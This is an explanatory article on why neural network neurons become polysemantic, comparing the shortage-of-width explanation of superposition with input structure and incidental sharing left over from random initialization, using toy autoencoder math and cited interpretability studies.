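# Input structure and network width as causes of polysemantic representations

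## Polysemantic neurons, overlapping features and width

A neuron in an artificial neural network is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are an obstacle for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. The usual explanation is that a network must represent more properties of its input than it has neurons, so some neurons represent more than one. A wide enough network should then have no polysemantic neurons. A rival explanation is that polysemanticity comes from the data, specifically from which properties appear together, how neighbouring items get mixed, and what relations a task requires. In that case, some neurons would still be polysemantic in a network with more neurons than properties.

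### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each neuron in a layer produces one number in that layer's output. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

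Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier, is a well-known polysemantic neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe how it responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. They used feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image until it excites the neuron strongly. The resulting images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they concluded that the neuron was not responding to some subtle shape common to all three. Polysemantic neurons also make a network's weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

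Researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and checking whether they fall into distinct groups. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) used this method to identify an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and a neuron in the language model GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives like "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. These groupings are weaker evidence than they appear, because coherent patterns turn up among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons, according to a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues cited in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). In language models, a neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may also be responding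 to the word "bank" rather than to two concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) treats this kind of word identity as a confound in measures of superposition.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this word is a month". Nothing obliges a network to give a feature a neuron of its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work from the hypothesis that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, that is, to a particular combination of neurons. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on have the values f₁, f₂, f₃ on some input, and w₁, w₂, w₃ are their feature directions, the activation vector h is the sum

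h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Features may be complicated functions of the input, but the activations are a weighted sum of the feature values. A feature has its own neuron in the special case where its direction lies along one axis.

Two feature directions overlap to the degree that they are not at right angles, and the cosine of the angle between them measures this: 0 for orthogonal directions, 1 for identical ones, −1 for opposite ones. Overlap matters because of what happens when a later layer reads a feature back. Suppose every direction has length 1 and the later layer reads feature 1 by taking the inner product of h with w₁. The result is

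w₁·h = f₁ + (w₁·w₂)f₂ + (w₁·w₃)f₃ + …

The first term is the wanted signal. The remaining terms are interference, which the readout picks up from other active features because their directions overlap with w₁. If all the cosines are 0, there is no interference.

### Rotation, bottlenecks and overlap with room to spare

If two neurons represent two features along the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), each neuron responds to only one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). The neurons' activations are then 0.71 and 0.71 when only feature 1 is active with value 1, and −0.71 and 0.71 when only feature 2 is active with value 1. Both neurons now respond to both features, so an observer who looked at either one would call it polysemantic. The features still do not interfere, because the inner product of their directions is −0.5 + 0.5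 = 0, which makes the cosine 0.

Larger numbers make the point plainer. Let feature 1 have the value 3 and feature 2 the value 1. The neurons then read 1.41 and 2.83. The second reading alone is ambiguous, since values of 1 and 3, or of 4 and 0, would produce it too. Reading along w₁ returns exactly 3 and reading along w₂ exactly 1. The network has lost nothing; the observer was looking along the wrong axes. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this a trivial way for a representation to be spread over neurons, because it leaves the geometry unchanged. (A ReLU applied to these readings would erase the negative one. That is why neuron axes can matter in layers with an activation function, and why Elhage and colleagues expect features to have some tendency to line up with them.)

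Superposition therefore has to be defined in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) defines it for a set of features using two conditions. Each feature must overlap with at least one other, meaning that their directions have a nonzero inner product. There must also be a decoder, a function from the activations back to feature values, that recovers every feature in the set to a chosen tolerance. The paper measures recovery by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance, so perfect recovery scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. Under this definition, the rotated pair is not in superposition because its features don't overlap, and neither is a set of overlapping features that no decoder can recover to the chosen tolerance.

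Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" more narrowly, to mean having more features than dimensions. A layer in that condition is a bottleneck, and some overlap is unavoidable because a space has no more mutually orthogonal directions than dimensions. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. Each feature is independently on for 5% of inputs. A ReLU decoder interprets a positive activation as feature 1 and a negative one as feature 2. It fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and the activation is the same as if both were off. This happens on one input in 400, so R² is about 0.95 for each feature. The best linear decoder cannot exceed an R² of 0.5, however rare the features are. The code therefore meets the definition of superposition only if the decoder is nonlinear.

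Overlap can also occur at sufficient width, meaning that the layer has at least as many dimensions as features, so every feature could have its own orthogonal direction. In the earlier example of two features in two neurons, suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which have a cosine of 0.5. The first neuron responds to both features. If only feature 2 is active, with value 1, reading along w₁ gives 0.5 instead of the correct 0. Reading along (1, −0.58) instead recovers feature 1 exactly and picks up nothing from feature 2. Such a correction exists for every feature whenever no direction is a weighted sum of the others, which is possible only if there are at least as many dimensions as features. In this example, the corrected vector is only about 15% longer than w₁ and amplifies noise in the activations by the same proportion. Overlap at sufficient width therefore need not lose information,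 which makes it less puzzling that a network might tolerate it, although it still makes the network harder to interpret neuron by neuron.

The first neuron responds to two unrelated features in the rotated pair, the bottleneck and the roomy layer, so observing that neuron alone does little to distinguish the three cases. Telling them apart requires knowing the feature directions and the number of features. In a small model built for the purpose, the experimenter chose the features and can read their directions off the weights. In a trained language model, researchers have to estimate the directions and the number, and they usually don't know what the features are.

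Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, for neurons tuned to mixtures of task variables. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes such neurons in the prefrontal cortex. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques as they learned a rule combining colour and shape, and found that randomly mixed responses gave way to responses selective for the rule.

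### Which width, and how many features

"Wider" is ambiguous for a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, because its parts have different widths. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the central component as the residual stream, a running vector for each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Attention heads, which move information between positions, work in much smaller spaces, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. MLP layers, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, typically have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

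A set of features can therefore fit easily in one part of a model but not in another. Suppose a task needs 200 features, and the model has a stream of 1,000 dimensions, 4,000 neurons in each MLP layer and heads of 64 dimensions. The stream and the neurons could hold all 200 features orthogonally, but a head that had to carry them all at once could not. There is also more demand for space in the stream than its size suggests. Halfway through a 50-layer model, by the 2021 paper's arithmetic, the layers so far contain 100 neurons for every stream dimension they write to.

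The stream also differs from an MLP layer in that it has no special axes. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a single coordinate of the stream is polysemantic, and it is more useful to ask how directions overlap. In an MLP layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so questions about single neurons are at least well posed.

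Whether a layer is wide enough depends on how many neurons it has and how many features it must represent, and the number of features is harder to determine. Suppose a layer must represent an object with one of five colours and one of five shapes. If the features are the individual colours and shapes, there are 10. If they are colour-and-shape pairs, there are 25. A layer of 12 neurons is wide enough for 10 features but is a bottleneck for 25. Olah discusses both kinds of code and warns about linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations to predict a property. In a network with one neuron per pair, a probe for "red" would succeed, but Olah thinks it is wrong to say that such a network has a "red" feature. Counting successful probes would therefore give the wrong number of features.

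The claim that enough width eliminates polysemantic neurons also risks being circular. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to give, and say that they wrote with one working definition in mind, "neurons in sufficiently large models". If a feature is defined as whatever a large enough network gives a neuron to, the claim is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. Researchers can test the claim only if they define the features independently of the network's neurons, for instance by constructing the data.

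### A weak and a strong form of the claim

The claim that input structure causes polysemanticity has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, the structure of the input raises the number of features that a network must represent, and so the width it needs. For example, a task about ten items might need a feature for each item, or one for each of the 45 pairs of items. A layer of 20 neurons has enough neurons for the items but too few for the pairs. The weak form adds to the shortage-of-width explanation by identifying a source of the need for width, and it still implies that a wide enough network would meet that need.

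The strong form of the claim is that input structure causes overlap at any width. For example, if two features nearly always appear together, training might settle on directions less than 90 degrees apart even though orthogonal ones were available. More width would then not remove the overlap, or not reliably. If width increases while the data stay fixed, overlap should fall to zero under the weak form once the width reaches the number of features, but level off above zero under the strong form.

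*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes polysemanticity to co-occurrence, meaning that two features are active on the same input, rather than to correlation. Two features that are each independently active on 90% of inputs have zero correlation but appear together on 81% of inputs. The theory concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned directions. It derives their polysemanticity from the need to keep errors small under a limit on the rate, which is roughly the amount of information the code may use. Input structure is therefore a cause together with a constraint, and the theory leaves open what input structure would do in a network without such a constraint.

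It is also hard to tell what causes polysemanticity in trained models. Besides too little width, possible causes include rotation away from the neuron axes and neuron sharing left over from random starting weights and training noise. Such sharing can occur even when there are plenty of spare neurons. Shi and colleagues conclude that the relative contributions of the competing explanations "have not been measured". In 2026, researchers were still disputing how polysemantic neurons are.

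In the meantime the evidence comes from separate studies, most of them of small models, and what each can show depends on its design. Three questions sort them:

- Was the width of the layer under study at least the number of features?
- Did the researchers vary the width?
- Did they vary the structure of the input while the width stayed fixed?

A study of a bottleneck cannot establish the strong form of the claim, because some overlap would appear there whatever the data. A study at a single width, even an ample one, cannot show whether overlap tends to zero as width grows. And without a comparison between differently structured inputs at the same width, any remaining overlap could come from initialization or the training penalties rather than the data.

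Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders, networks that must reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer. The input had 12 features whose correlations ran in a cycle, and the researchers varied the width of the hidden layer up to 12. With a ReLU in the decoder and fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle that mirrored the cycle in the data. Between six and ten dimensions, they formed opposed pairs. At 12, the overlap vanished and each feature had its own orthogonal direction. Because the experiment varied the width and reached the number of features, the result counts in favour of the weak form and against the strong one.

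How much it matters is unclear. The decoder in these autoencoders reuses the encoder's directions, as in the formula for w₁·h above, so any remaining overlap adds errors to the output, which training penalizes. A network that learns its readouts separately could undo the overlap in the next layer, as the vector (1, −0.58) did, so training would penalize overlap less. The sweep across widths also used only one pattern of correlations, so it does not show the effect of varying the input.

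## The shortage-of-width explanation

The standard argument that a shortage of width makes features overlap comes from a small autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data. By the same reasoning, overlap should disappear once a layer has as many dimensions as features.

### The toy autoencoder

The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance, independently of the others. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx. Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i, so h is the weighted sum of feature directions from the previous section. The model then tries to rebuild the input as

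x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, and the bias b adds a constant to each result. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much the error on feature i counts.

Without the final ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. Representing more features lowers the first sum, and overlap between them raises the second. Elhage and colleagues point out that a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. It keeps the m most important and drops the rest.

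The ReLU reduces the error caused by interference. If one feature is on alone and its direction has a negative inner product with another feature's direction, the other feature's reading is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive readings too, but it also shrinks the readings of features that are on. Most of the remaining error then occurs when several features are on at once, which becomes rare as sparsity rises.

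In one example, a network had only two dimensions to represent five features of differing importance. When the features were always on, it gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two opposed pairs and dropped the least important one. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon. A feature can therefore have its own dimension, share one, or not be represented.

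### Two features in one dimension, then in two

The earlier example of two features stored with opposite signs in one dimension, h = x₁ − x₂, also shows why sharing a dimension helps. Suppose each feature is on independently for a fraction p of inputs, with the value 1. The model could instead store only feature 1 and always output 0 for feature 2. The table gives the total squared error for every input under each option, with a bias of zero.

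| Features on | Probability | h at opposite signs | Error at opposite signs | Error with feature 2 dropped | Error with two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only 1 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only 2 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 2p² | p | 0 |

Shi and colleagues observe that sharing has a lower error than dropping whenever p is below one half. For features that are on 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with dropping. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing, because a model that drops feature 2 can use the bias to output the feature's average value, p, instead of 0. Its error is then p(1 − p), and the break-even point moves to one third.

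Whether sharing is best also depends on the features' relative importance. If errors on feature 2 are weighted I times as heavily as errors on feature 1, the expected loss is (1 + I)p² for sharing, Ip for dropping feature 2 and p for dropping feature 1. Sharing is therefore best when p is below both I/(1 + I) and 1/(1 + I). If one feature is a tenth as important as the other, sharing is best only when each is on for less than about 9% of inputs.

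Elhage and colleagues mapped these regions with trained models. They varied the second feature's importance, from 0.1 to 10, and how often the features appeared, from every input to 1% of inputs, and trained ten models at each setting. Their phase diagram has the same three regions. The boundaries are mostly sharp because the best solution switches abruptly when another arrangement's loss becomes lower. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, later solved a version without biases exactly and found another region. When the features are common and both important, the two weights can settle near 0.71 with the same sign, so the model does not distinguish the features.

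A second dimension removes the trade-off. With w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), the output equals the input in all four cases, however frequent or important the features are. Overlap between the two directions now only adds error. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c and no bias, the average error is 2pc² if c is positive and 2p²c² if c is negative, so it is zero only when c = 0.

The incentive to remove overlap is much weaker for negative cosines. At p = 0.05, a cosine of 0.5 carries a penalty of 0.025, and a cosine of −0.5 carries a twentieth of that. The factor p² is the probability that both features are on, assuming they are independent. If they were never on together, a negative overlap would carry no penalty at any width. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give marine biology and abstract algebra as subjects that could share dimensions with little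 penalty because texts rarely involve both. They distinguish this "incidental" interference from "structural" interference, in which features share a subspace because of how they relate, as the days of the week might.

### Feature capacity and the kurtosis threshold

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i, the fraction of a dimension that it occupies, as

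Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature orthogonal to all others has capacity 1. Each member of an isolated opposed pair has 1/2, and each feature in a regular pentagon has 2/5. The capacities in a layer add up to at most m. They can also add up to less: two directions in a plane with a cosine of 0.5 have capacity 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 each, which leaves 0.4 of a dimension unused.

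To find the best way of spending the budget, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that computes something rather than copying its input. The target is a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has to approximate this sum with m neurons that square their inputs. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the expected loss is

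(k − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

with the second sum again over pairs of different features. The number k is the kurtosis, here the average of a feature's fourth power. It is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is on with probability p, with values spread evenly around zero, k = 9/(5p). A feature that is always on has a kurtosis of 1.8, and one that is on 5% of the time has a kurtosis of 36. As k rises, getting each feature's own strength right matters more and avoiding overlap matters relatively less.

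The threshold of 3 comes from asking what a little more capacity is worth. After choosing the best length for wᵢ, the reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity is 2gᵢ², where

gᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2).

If k is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so returns diminish and it can be best to divide a dimension among features. If k is below 3, returns increase, and it is best to give whole dimensions to the m most important features and nothing to the others. If k is exactly 3, returns are constant, and sharing a dimension has no advantage.

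For k above 3, the best allocation gives gᵢ the same value, λ, for every feature that shares a dimension. Since gᵢ falls from (k − 1)vᵢ/2 at zero capacity to vᵢ at full capacity, a feature gets a whole dimension if vᵢ is above λ, nothing if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1), and part of a dimension in between. At a kurtosis of 36, the lower cutoff is about 6% of λ, so even fairly unimportant features get some capacity.

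These statistics affect the allocation only while dimensions are scarce. More capacity always reduces the loss, so if m is at least n, every feature receives capacity 1. Both sums in the loss are then zero, whatever the kurtosis. Importance still determines the length of each direction, but not the angles between directions.

Scherlis and colleagues also ran Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder with six features and found signs of this dependence on scarcity. In three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, but this did not happen in five dimensions.

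### The prediction for wide layers

The autoencoder gives the same result for any number of independent features. If m is at least n, orthogonal directions of length 1 make WᵀW the identity matrix, and with b = 0 the loss is zero. Overlapping directions cannot reach zero loss. To reproduce every value of feature i when it is on alone, the model needs |wᵢ|² = 1 and bᵢ = 0. When feature j is also on, the output for feature i becomes xᵢ + (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ, which equals xᵢ only if wᵢ·wⱼ = 0. Independent features are sometimes on together, so every pair must be orthogonal.

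For networks narrower than that, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on overlap. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared cosines, summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, come to at least n(n − m)/m. For 100 features, this makes the root-mean-square cosine at least 0.44 in 5 dimensions, 0.20 in 20 and 0.10 in 50, and the limit falls to zero in 100. A model can go below this limit only by dropping features. Ivanov and colleagues proved that when the features in the toy model use all the available capacity, they settle into tight frames, which spread directions evenly over the subspace they occupy. Equal-length directions reach the minimum overlap when they are spread evenly in this way.

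Even if features have orthogonal directions, a neuron in the toy model may still represent several features, because the hidden layer has no activation function and its axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer in a second model, with ten features and five neurons. When features were active in at least about half of inputs, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active in 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and all the neurons were polysemantic. The ReLU thus encouraged features to align with neurons, but sparsity overrode this effect when there were too few neurons.

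The prediction is about the weights that minimize a loss based only on reconstruction error. Training may not reach those weights, and real features are often correlated. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders still behaved as predicted, even with correlated features.

### Widening a bottleneck from 5 to 20 dimensions

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) retrained the toy autoencoder at two widths to examine whether real transformers resemble a network short of width. The paper mainly presents a method for reading concepts from the signs of individual dimensions in a transformer. In the toy experiment, they measured the overlap between feature directions and the mutual information between the signs of pairs of hidden dimensions, which is how much knowing the sign of one dimension reveals about the sign of the other, on a scale from 0 to 1 bit.

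| Hidden dimensions | Features in the data | Features represented | Features per dimension | Mean absolute cosine | Mean mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.333 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 40 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.333 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 100 | 17 | 4.1 | 0.345 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 100 | 41 | 2.2 | 0.052 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 200 | 46 | 2.5 | 0.068 | 0.006 |

Mean overlap fell from about 0.33 to 0.05–0.07. This fits the shortage-of-width explanation, but it overstates how much sharing disappeared. If every feature belongs to an opposed pair, ten features in 5 dimensions have a mean absolute cosine of 0.11, and forty features in 20 dimensions have one of 0.026, even though each feature has half a dimension in both cases. The mean falls because each feature is orthogonal to more of the others. Features per dimension is a better measure of sharing, and it fell only from 3.2–4.1 to 2.2–2.5.

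The lower limit on squared cosines supports the same conclusion. With 41 features in 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine must be at least 0.16, which is three times the mean absolute cosine that Nalagatla and colleagues measured. Most pairs must therefore have been nearly orthogonal, while a few overlapped strongly.

The experiment also does not test the main prediction, because even the wider layer had at most one dimension for every five features in the data. Each setting used a single random seed, and sparsity changed along with width, since the two runs with 100 features had different sparsities.

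Nalagatla and colleagues measured mutual information between the signs of dimensions in four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and found average values below 0.004 bits. They conclude that a bottleneck does not appear to constrain real transformers, though they add that they have not refuted superposition. The inference is weak because this quantity differs from overlap between feature directions, which they did not measure in the language models. The 20-dimensional toy model also scored only about 0.006 bits while representing more than twice as many features as it had dimensions, so a low score is compatible with a severe shortage of width. As some evidence on the other side, Shi and colleagues cite the finding that loss in language models falls with width roughly as a toy model of superposition predicts.

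### How wide is wide enough

Applying the prediction to a real model requires knowing how many features it has. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite work that identified about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The researchers who found them thought the list was probably still "orders of magnitude short". With that many features, a sufficiently wide model would need millions of dimensions, far more than the tens of thousands in a large model's residual stream. Many of the missing features may be very rare. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models have information about people with only modest public profiles, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

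The number of neurons needed also depends on what a layer does with its features. Three numbers can be stored without overlap in three dimensions, but computing their absolute values takes six neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and each term needs its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on this task with three features and six neurons, and it learned this solution. With 100 features and 40 neurons, neurons had single meanings when features were common, but every neuron was highly polysemantic when each feature was on for one input in a thousand.

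Adler and Shavit compare storing features with computing them when overlap is allowed. Their main task is to compute M new yes-or-no features in parallel, each true when two given input features are both true. Specifying which pairs to combine, and in what order to output the results, takes on the order of M log M bits. A network with a fixed number of square layers, each n neurons wide, has on the order of n² parameters. If each parameter holds a constant number of bits, n² must be at least on the order of M log M, so the network needs at least on the order of √(M log M) neurons.

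They also construct a network that performs the computation without errors using on the order of √M · log M neurons, provided that only a few input features are true at once. Storing M sparse features without computing on them can take as few as log M dimensions. For a million features, ignoring constant factors that could be large, that means about 20 dimensions for storage and about 4,500 neurons for computation, compared with a million neurons if each feature had its own.

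These bounds cover simple logical tasks, chiefly pairwise ANDs and rearrangements of the inputs, and they assume that a single architecture can perform any task in the family, given suitable parameters. The limit on computation is looser if the order of the outputs does not matter. The resources the construction needs grow exponentially with the number of features active together. Real networks also handle continuous quantities, so we can infer little from these bounds about the width that a particular language model needs.

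These results suggest why adding neurons may not end a shortage. In these tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, so doubling the number of neurons nearly quadruples that limit. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from the gap between storing and computing features that models are probably under strong pressure to compress their computation into as few neurons as possible.

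## Shared neurons left over from training

Even when a layer has enough neurons to give every feature its own, training can leave two unrelated features sharing one. In the 2024 workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to the network's random initial weights. Their earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, gives the derivation and the main experiment.

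### An autoencoder with neurons to spare

The model is Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder without the biases, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx), with at least as many neurons (m) as features (n). Every training input is one-hot (exactly one feature is 1 and the rest are 0), so no pair of features is more closely related than any other.

Training also penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the activations. This is an L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. When only feature i is on, the activation vector is simply wᵢ, so the loss is

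Σᵢ [(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁],

where j runs over the other features and ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of wᵢ.

The L1 penalty ties features to single neurons. Without it, any rotation of the directions would work equally well. A direction of length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it lies along one neuron's axis, and 1.41 if split evenly between two. Lecomte reported that in the experiments that counted polysemantic neurons, every weight ended at 0 or close to 1 or −1.

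Apart from the L1 penalty, the loss is zero whenever all directions have length 1 and no two have a positive inner product. Giving each feature its own neuron satisfies this. Putting two features on one neuron with opposite signs does too, because it causes errors only when both features are on, which never happens in one-hot data. The L1 penalty is λ per feature in both cases, so the loss doesn't favour the arrangement without sharing.

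### From random weights to a shared neuron

The weights start as independent random values with a standard deviation of about 1/√m, which spreads each feature over all the neurons. With constant factors dropped, gradient descent then changes each direction at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = (1 − |wᵢ|²)wᵢ − Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ).

The first term enlarges every weight in proportion to its size, until the direction has length 1. The last term pulls every nonzero weight towards zero at the same fixed rate. So weights larger than λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) grow, and smaller ones shrink. If λ is 0.01 and |wᵢ|² is 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.2 then grows at a rate of 0.01, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As the small weights disappear, |wᵢ|² moves closer to 1 and the threshold rises, which eliminates larger and larger weights until only one remains. By default this is the weight that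 was largest at the start, so chance determines which neuron represents the feature.

*Incidental polysemanticity* also derives how long this takes if features do not interfere. The number of neurons representing a feature falls with time t as 1/(λt)², and reaches one at about t = 1/λ. For 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001, the values used in the paper's simulations, the formula gives about 10,000 neurons at time 1,000, 100 at time 10,000 and one at time 100,000.

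The middle term, the interference, is weak at first because random directions in a wide layer are nearly orthogonal. It matters once two features have each contracted to a few neurons and share one. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the inner product is positive and both weights shrink. At least one soon drops to zero, and that feature ends up represented elsewhere. If the signs are opposite, the inner product is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the interference vanishes. The report calls the first case a malign collision and the second a benign one.

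After a benign collision, the L1 penalty keeps the features together. If one of them rotated by a small angle θ towards an empty neuron, its L1 norm would rise from 1 to cos θ + sin θ, or roughly 1 + θ, and nothing else in the loss would improve. Gradient descent would undo the rotation, even though moving the feature all the way to the empty neuron would leave the loss unchanged.

### Counting the collisions

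The expected number of collisions follows from the same reasoning as the number of shared birthdays in a group. Two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n(n − 1)/(2m) pairs collide. Half of these have opposite signs and persist, which leaves n(n − 1)/(4m) shared neurons, or roughly n²/(4m). For 100 features the numbers are:

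| Neurons | Expected colliding pairs | Expected shared neurons | Chance that no neuron is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 25 | near 0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 95% |

The last column is calculated as if collisions were independent. The first row is approximate because, with so few neurons, three or more features often start on the same neuron.

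To test the formula, the group trained the model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts about 64 shared neurons with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096. According to the report, the counts followed the predicted trend and the factor of 1/4 was "fairly accurate". Some sharing remained even with 16 neurons per feature. The theory behind the factor is incomplete because it does not establish how interference, feature growth and the penalty act together, or how often the largest starting weight loses its lead.

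### Features that are never on together

A commenter on the report objected that the result probably depends on the one-hot inputs. The commenter expected sharing to fall sharply, probably to zero, if each feature were on independently and often enough. The respondent agreed that the choice of inputs mattered but defended one-hot inputs as fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely appear together. At the time, neither side had an experiment that varied how often features appeared together.

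Separating rare features would reduce the error very little. By the previous section's formula, 2p², an opposed pair adds an average error of 0.000002 when each feature is on for 0.1% of inputs. Even for common features, a pair that had already settled on one neuron would tend to stay there, because a small rotation by θ reduces the error in proportion to θ² but raises the L1 penalty in proportion to θ. In this model, co-occurrence could prevent sharing only earlier in training, before the features had contracted to single neurons.

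One-hot data thus have some structure, because no two features are active at once. This mutual exclusion lets features share a neuron without increasing the loss. But it applies equally to every pair of features, so it cannot explain why only some pairs share a neuron, which is determined by the starting weights.

### Noise, and networks outside the toy model

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* names noise in the neurons as another cause besides regularization. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues had found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023) that training with noise implicitly adds three terms to the loss, which lead neurons to fire sparsely. Noise can therefore act like the L1 penalty, but not every kind would work in the toy autoencoder. Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron has the same distribution after any rotation, so it cannot favour the neuron axes. Noise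 that randomly adds or subtracts a fixed amount at each neuron lacks this symmetry, so it could favour them.

This may limit how far the result extends, because few networks are trained with an L1 penalty on their activations. *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges this and suggests activation functions and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations, as more common reasons for features to line up with neurons. It also suggests that two features could share a neuron without harm if they belonged to different contexts and the network used the context to tell them apart.

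Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte's group observed the mechanism in trained models as well as in stylized settings. This is evidence that it can occur outside the toy autoencoder, but not that it is common. Lecomte's group left open whether most polysemanticity in real networks is incidental or comes from a shortage of neurons, and whether the final weights alone are enough to distinguish the two.

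An L1 penalty can also reduce polysemanticity. In the toy models of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), too weak a penalty led to more polysemantic solutions, and too strong a penalty hurt task performance. This is compatible with shared neurons arising under an L1 penalty, because a penalty that gathers each feature onto one neuron removes the polysemanticity caused by spreading features across neurons but does not stop two features from gathering on the same neuron. In the same paper, models trained without the penalty but with negative initial biases were about as monosemantic and had a lower task loss, so the starting point of training affected polysemanticity here too.

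### What extra neurons buy

Making shared neurons rare takes far less width than eliminating them. The proportion of features that share a neuron is about n/(2m), so in a layer with ten neurons per feature, only about 5% of features share one. That might be acceptable to someone who wants a mostly readable layer. Eliminating sharing takes on the order of n² neurons. For the twelve million features that researchers identified in Claude 3 Sonnet, a layer would need 36 trillion neurons to reduce the expected number of shared neurons to one.

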